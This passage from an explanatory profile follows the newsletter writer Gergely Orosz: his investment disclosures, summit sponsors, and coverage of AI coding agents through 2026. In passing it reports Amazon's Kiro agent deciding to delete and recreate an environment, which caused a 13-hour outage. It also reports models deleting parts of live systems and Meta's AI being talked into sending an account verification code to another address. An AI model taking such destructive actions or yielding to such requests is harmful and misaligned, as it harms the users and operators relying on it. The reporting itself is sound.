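Orosz's private investments fit his rules less well. The ethics statement says he stopped investing in June 2022 because it creates bias, though he wasn't sure he had stopped for good. Another page on his site gives the date as July. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Investing and Advising* says he has taken on no new investments since 2022, then lists six active ones, beginning with Entire and Wordsmith AI.

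Neither entry has a date, but the companies' histories show that Orosz must have invested in both after he said he had stopped. Thomas Dohmke, who founded Entire, was still running GitHub in August 2025, when he announced that he would leave to start a company. Wordsmith, which makes AI tools for companies' legal departments, dates from 2023. The investment page also has the softer wording "not actively looking", which would allow for occasional exceptions, but a reader who sees only the ethics statement would still think he had made none.

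Orosz discloses his investments. Wordsmith's chief technology officer, Volodymyr Giginiak, read out the questions for the July 2026 question-and-answer episode, and the notes included the words "I'm an investor". Orosz has typically invested $5,000 to $15,000, a small amount compared with the newsletter's earnings. But publicity is valuable to a young company, and an audience of engineers heard Wordsmith's executive for over an hour.

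Orosz appeared on the summit's closing panel with Entire's Dohmke and Atlassian's chief technology officer. According to the attendee, Orosz called Entire's seed round, or first large investment, the biggest in the history of developer tools. If he already held his stake, he was praising a company he partly owned, and the audience needed to know that. The attendee didn't report whether he told them.

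Other companies on his list also appear in his work. Laura Tacho of DX spoke at the summit, and Orosz had been an investor in DX until Atlassian bought it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Details of incident.io's AI spend* covers how the company, in which he still has a stake, cut its monthly AI bill from $4,500 to $1,600 per developer. His rule is to disclose such connections to readers rather than avoid the subject.

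### Who hosted the summit

Statsig, which sells tools for testing software changes, hosted the summit and had also sponsored the podcast. In September 2025 OpenAI had announced that it was buying Statsig for $1.1 billion in stock and that Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, would become OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications. Raji spoke at the summit for OpenAI, alongside Tibo Sottiaux, who leads its coding agent, Codex. They reported that OpenAI's productivity had risen fivefold.

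OpenAI had agreed to buy Statsig, the summit's host, and Statsig's founder was on stage describing how well OpenAI's engineers were doing with a product OpenAI sells. Statsig's role as host was public, and nothing suggests that OpenAI paid for its place on the programme. Given the subject, Orosz would have had good reason to invite OpenAI whoever the host was.

The programme wasn't one-sided, either. A founder of Cursor, whose product competes with Codex, gave a talk, and Tacho presented figures showing that some organisations had twice as many customer-facing incidents after adopting AI. The attendee names nobody from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, also competes with Codex, but the agent's creator, Boris Cherny, has been a guest on The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast.

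The ethics statement covers articles, social media posts, podcast episodes and who pays when Orosz goes to other people's events, but it has no rule on who may pay for his own events.

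## How AI coding tools became a main subject

An AI coding tool is software that uses a language model to write, change or explain code. GitHub Copilot, the best-known early example, mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. A coding agent is an AI coding tool that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and tests itself. Orosz covered both as they appeared. In April 2024 he thought the excitement about AI might have peaked, but by January 2026 he had stopped writing code by hand.

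### From Copilot to Claude Code

While the Thursday column was still called The Scoop, GitHub published a survey on AI coding tools. A research agency had questioned 500 US developers at organisations of at least 1,000 people. GitHub sells Copilot, so it had an interest in the results. In *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools?*, Orosz said he had asked GitHub how the agency ran the survey, and he shared details about the respondents that GitHub had left out.

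He was just as wary of Devin, which the startup Cognition launched in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. In a headline that week, he asked whether the "AI developer" was a threat to jobs or a marketing stunt. On 4 April he saw several signs that AI hype had peaked and that things could soon cool down. Two weeks later, The Pragmatic Engineer reported that Cognition had toned down its claims and that an open-source tool had outperformed Devin. Orosz was right to doubt the launch, but things did not cool down as he expected.

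His readers were already using simpler tools. In his survey of 211 tech professionals that year, ChatGPT and Copilot got as many mentions as all other tools combined (Willison, 2024). Orosz concluded that the tools had too many advantages for developers to ignore, especially when starting a project or working in unfamiliar code. He also began reporting on the inner workings of the companies that made them, and in 2024 The Pragmatic Engineer published accounts of how OpenAI scaled ChatGPT to meet demand and how Anthropic builds products.

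In 2025 AI took up more of the newsletter. The Pragmatic Engineer opened the year with a guest post by Addy Osmani on the "hard truths" of AI-assisted coding, and in June it explained how Cursor had handled a hundredfold increase in load in a year. That month Orosz also gave a conference talk titled "Software engineering with LLMs in 2025: reality check". In September he published "How Claude Code is built", based on interviews with Boris Cherny and other founding members of the team.

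Orosz was not yet convinced. The same month, *The Pulse #145* (Orosz, 2025) covered language models that deleted things in companies' live systems. In November he asked whether OpenAI was inflating a bubble.

### The essay of January 2026

Orosz changed his mind during a winter break. He had been meaning for months to let larger companies buy group subscriptions without his help and to improve the admin panel he had built for the newsletter. He used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for both jobs and put a few hundred lines of code into production. He would prompt the model, review its code, make sure the tests passed and prompt it again.

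Orosz then did the same from his phone. He connected the web version of Claude Code to GitHub, which held his code, and typed instructions into the Claude app. Claude sent back pull requests, which are proposed changes for someone to review. Each one triggered automated tests, and Orosz read and accepted the changes while travelling. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026) admits that this work was low-risk and that automated tests covered all the business logic, neither of which is true of a lot of commercial software.

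In the essay, published on 6 January, he collected similar accounts from other engineers. He pointed out that some had an interest because they worked for companies that sell AI tools. Others did not, such as David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who had left years before, called AI coding tools overhyped in October 2025 and reversed that judgement on 26 December. Orosz put the tipping point at the model releases of November and December. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) agrees about the timing and gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 used with Claude Code.

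The essay is weaker on the March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write nearly all code. Orosz had doubted the forecast, but now wrote that it "came to pass in December", because AI had written all of Cherny's contributions to Claude Code that month. But Cherny is one engineer, and he was working on the tool he had created. Orosz noted that outsiders can't check the claim because Claude Code is closed source, and that Cherny has a reason to show the tool off. He believed the claim because "I've talked with Boris and trust him" and because it matched his own experience. For his own projects, written in TypeScript with common web frameworks, he thought it was true enough that AI could generate 90% of the code.

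For the rest of the essay he assumed that many teams would reach that level during 2026, most likely startups and teams beginning a new product with no old code to understand. He expected several kinds of expertise to lose value:

- Product managers and designers can build their own prototypes, so they no longer need a developer to make an idea real.
- Knowing several programming languages matters less when any engineer can ask an AI to add a feature to unfamiliar code, or to explain it.
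- Startups have less reason to hire separate specialists for the parts of a product that users see (the frontend) and the servers behind it (the backend).
- An agent can take a well-written bug report or small feature request and implement it. Cursor's team already passed every such ticket to its own tool, and a developer then accepted the result or worked on it further.
- Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, is slower by hand than describing the change to an AI.

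He thought developers could sometimes stop reading generated code closely, for instance in a proof of concept, but not when extending mature software or when security mattered.

Conffab's *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (2026) reproduces an outline in which Orosz expects more demand for tech lead traits and for solid engineers who aren't just "coders". He thinks startups will expect everyone to be "product-minded", that is, to think about what customers need. He also warns that more generated code will lead to more problems, that weak engineering practices will start to hurt sooner, and that developers' work-life balance might suffer.

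This list suits Orosz well, as he had led projects at Uber, preferred companies where engineers talk to customers, and written a book on becoming a senior engineer. But he also wrote in *The grief when AI writes most of the code* that it "feels like something valuable is being taken away". He recalled how daunting his first C class was, how lost he felt in his first job with a complex codebase, the years it took to get good, and the pleasure of compiling something complicated and seeing it work.

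### Six themes from two events

In February 2026 Orosz attended a two-day workshop in Deer Valley, Utah, to which Martin Fowler and the consultancy Thoughtworks had invited about 50 people. Fowler and 16 others had written the Agile Manifesto, a short statement of principles for developing software, at a nearby ski resort 25 years earlier. A few days after the workshop, Orosz hosted his own summit. In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*, Orosz (2026) promised "six predictions" from the two events, but most of them are themes that people discussed there rather than forecasts.

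He started with data from Laura Tacho, which showed that 92% of developers used AI coding assistants at least once a month and that, by their own estimate, they saved about four hours a week. Tacho argued that AI amplifies an organisation's existing traits. She contrasted organisations whose customer-facing incidents had doubled with others where they had halved.

The second theme was the "AI-native" team. Rajeev Rajan, Atlassian's chief technology officer, said that some of his teams wrote no code by hand and produced two to five times as much. That is hard to reconcile with Tacho's average saving of four hours, a tenth of a normal working week. But Rajan may have been describing his best teams, and producing more code isn't the same as saving time. He also admitted he had bought his own laptop over the holidays to try Claude Code, because corporate IT sometimes stopped him from installing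 things.

The third theme in Utah, and the one that surprised Orosz most, was how fast everyone was moving. Ryanair had launched its iPhone app six years after the app stores opened, but now makers of tractors and industrial products were adopting coding agents at the same time as startups. He found no company that was waiting to see what happened, though such a company would be less likely to send someone to a workshop on the future of software.

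His firmest prediction was that teams would shrink, which he called a certainty. About 20 engineering leaders told him theirs were already getting smaller, and one at a 200-year-old agricultural company said that teams of six to ten were shrinking to three or four. Rajan, however, had told the summit that Atlassian's teams were not necessarily shrinking.

The last three themes were about people and methods. Engineering leaders said privately that mid-level engineers were falling behind, because new graduates were more productive with the tools and senior engineers had more experience. Orosz thought refactoring would still matter when AI writes most of the code. He also saw a return to practices from Extreme Programming, which predates the Agile Manifesto.

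One exception to the trend was an engineer he met in San Francisco who worked on embedded systems, the software inside devices, and still wrote most of his C and assembly by hand. But agents had been generating between a third and a half of his code since Opus 4.5 came out, and the share was rising.

### What readers reported

Orosz and his researcher, Elin Nilsson, surveyed the newsletter's readers again in January and February 2026, and more than 900 responded. The form took 10 to 15 minutes and most questions were optional. Orosz and Nilsson offered a detailed report to respondents who left an email address.

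According to COR Summit's summary of the results, 95% of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, and 56% did at least 70% of their engineering work with AI. Claude Code had become the most-used tool about eight months after its release, and 46% chose it as the tool they loved most, against 19% for Cursor and 9% for Copilot. At small startups 75% used Claude Code, while at companies with more than 10,000 employees Copilot led with 56%. COR Summit attributes Copilot's lead there to existing contracts and IT departments' preference for Microsoft.

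The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) adds that leaders were more positive about AI than engineers, and that engineers at staff level and above used agents the most.

A second article covered the effects on people's work. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that about 15% of respondents mentioned the cost of the tools, and that some described running into usage limits. *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2026) mainly found that AI amplifies engineers' existing tendencies rather than turning them all into the same kind of worker. Tacho had said much the same about organisations.

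These numbers describe people who subscribe to a newsletter about software engineering and were willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about AI. Other surveys rank the tools differently. JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 10,000 developers. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (gu-log, 2026) reports from that survey that 29% used Copilot at work in January 2026 and 18% used Claude Code. Both surveys show Claude Code use rising, and JetBrains had it at only about 3% in the spring of 2025. Orosz's readers are probably a good guide to what keen engineers are switching to, but a poor one to what most developers use.

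### The case for slowing down

Orosz described how Uber measured the effect of AI. Engineers who used agents heavily produced 52% more pull requests than those who used AI less, but he noticed that nobody had mentioned quality. A week later, in March, he examined quality and wrote about the damage from AI agents in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026).

Orosz began with a bug on Claude's website. On every visit, the text box appeared before the page had finished loading a customer's subscription details. When the details loaded a second later, the box reset and erased whatever the customer had typed. Claude Code was generating about 80% of Anthropic's code, and apparently nobody there had noticed the bug. Orosz complained publicly, and the bug was gone three days later.

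Orosz relied on the Financial Times for his account of Amazon. The newspaper had seen an internal note about a "trend of incidents" in the retail business, some of them involving AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers there now needed a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. At Amazon's cloud division, engineers had let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Orosz blamed the engineers for giving the agent too much freedom, but also companies that push staff to use agents for as much as possible.

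Meta was one of them. A manager there told him that performance reviews now considered how many tokens each engineer used, tokens being the small units of text that AI companies charge for. High use didn't earn a good review by itself, but someone with little impact and low use looked like an obvious poor performer. Engineers therefore had a reason to use more AI whether or not it improved their work.

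In June, Orosz (2026) wrote in *Ideas* that developers were generating at least twice as much code as six months earlier, which was hurting quality and reliability, and announced a keynote in Budapest called "Slow down to speed up". According to a machine-generated summary of a conference talk from the same month, YouTube Summaries' *The state of AI and software engineering in mid-2026* (2026), he described a flaw that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking Meta's AI to send a verification code to a different email address. He said AI had both written and reviewed the code. He connected the failure to engineers inflating their token use, to layoffs of about 8,000 people in May, and to Meta's decision to move 40% of Instagram's trust-and-safety staff to labelling data for AI.

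The summary is less reliable on details. It says the Anthropic manager dismissed the website bug, but Orosz reported in March that the manager had confirmed a fix was coming. It also calls the interruption to the cost calculator a "major outage".

Orosz also said that engineers reflexively approved most AI-written pull requests, and that the few who checked them properly were overworked, got little credit and were quitting. He advised engineers to run no more agents in a day than they could review or verify, to use some of the agents' time to clean up old code, and to make sure they understood a fix even when an agent had made it. Money was another reason to limit AI use. Uber had spent its AI budget for the year by March and then capped each engineer's AI spending at $1,500 a month.

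### Access to the AI companies

Orosz depends on AI companies for some of his most popular articles, and they could stop talking to him. That risk could make a writer gentler on them, even without the separate problem of sponsorship. Orosz accepted Cherny's claim about Claude Code partly because he knew and trusted Cherny.

Orosz still criticised Anthropic. The Pragmatic Engineer released a podcast episode with Cherny on 4 March 2026, and the article that opened with Anthropic's broken website came out 13 days later. In late June, Orosz (2026) argued in *Slow down to speed up* that companies might be wise to slow down, and told subscribers in the same issue that he was about to spend a week and a half visiting AI labs and startups in San Francisco.

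Orosz was lenient with Anthropic in the end. He concluded that moving fast with "okay quality" seemed to make good business sense, since the company could fix problems later and still be months ahead of its competitors. He thought Amazon had more to lose because customers expect it to be reliable. The distinction is fair, though paying customers who kept losing their text might have disagreed.

Orosz also got his critical material without relying on official access. Any customer could see the bug on Claude's website, the Amazon documents came through the Financial Times, and his source at Meta was a manager describing how the company judged its staff. Interviews with the people who built Claude Code are good for learning how it works but less likely to reveal what has gone wrong with it.

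### His own use of AI

Orosz writes his articles without AI. In the July 2026 question-and-answer episode, according to YouTube Summaries, he said that AI drafts don't sound like him and that the valuable part of writing is the thinking, not the typing. He uses AI for research, and he is building the newsletter's own subscriber and support systems with Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. One practical difference between code and articles is that he can run tests to check whether code works.

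He argued that companies don't have to give up quality to gain speed. An early prototype can be full of hacks, he said, but a product that brings in most of a company's revenue needs real discipline, and AI has made cleaning up old code easy enough that there is less excuse for leaving it. He suspected that AI's biggest value so far was in cutting costs. He likened it to cloud computing, which became part of everyone's infrastructure, rather than to smartphones, which created new markets. In August, Orosz (2026) gave an example in *The Pulse*, reporting that the software company Asana had moved to a new testing framework in two weeks, a job it would otherwise have put off for years.

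He expected strong demand in five years for engineers who understand trade-offs and choose the right tool without ego. Finding a job was already harder than that forecast suggests. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026) drew on more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers. Experienced candidates felt that employers were ignoring them, while employers had given up on applications because AI-generated ones filled their inboxes. The summary of the July episode does not cover wider risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of it.

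Outside evidence supports his view that companies still need people to supervise agents, at least for now. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that, in a late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 68% preferred a single predictable agent to a complicated arrangement of several. These results can't establish how many developers companies will employ in 2031, the part of Orosz's forecast that matters most to his readers.
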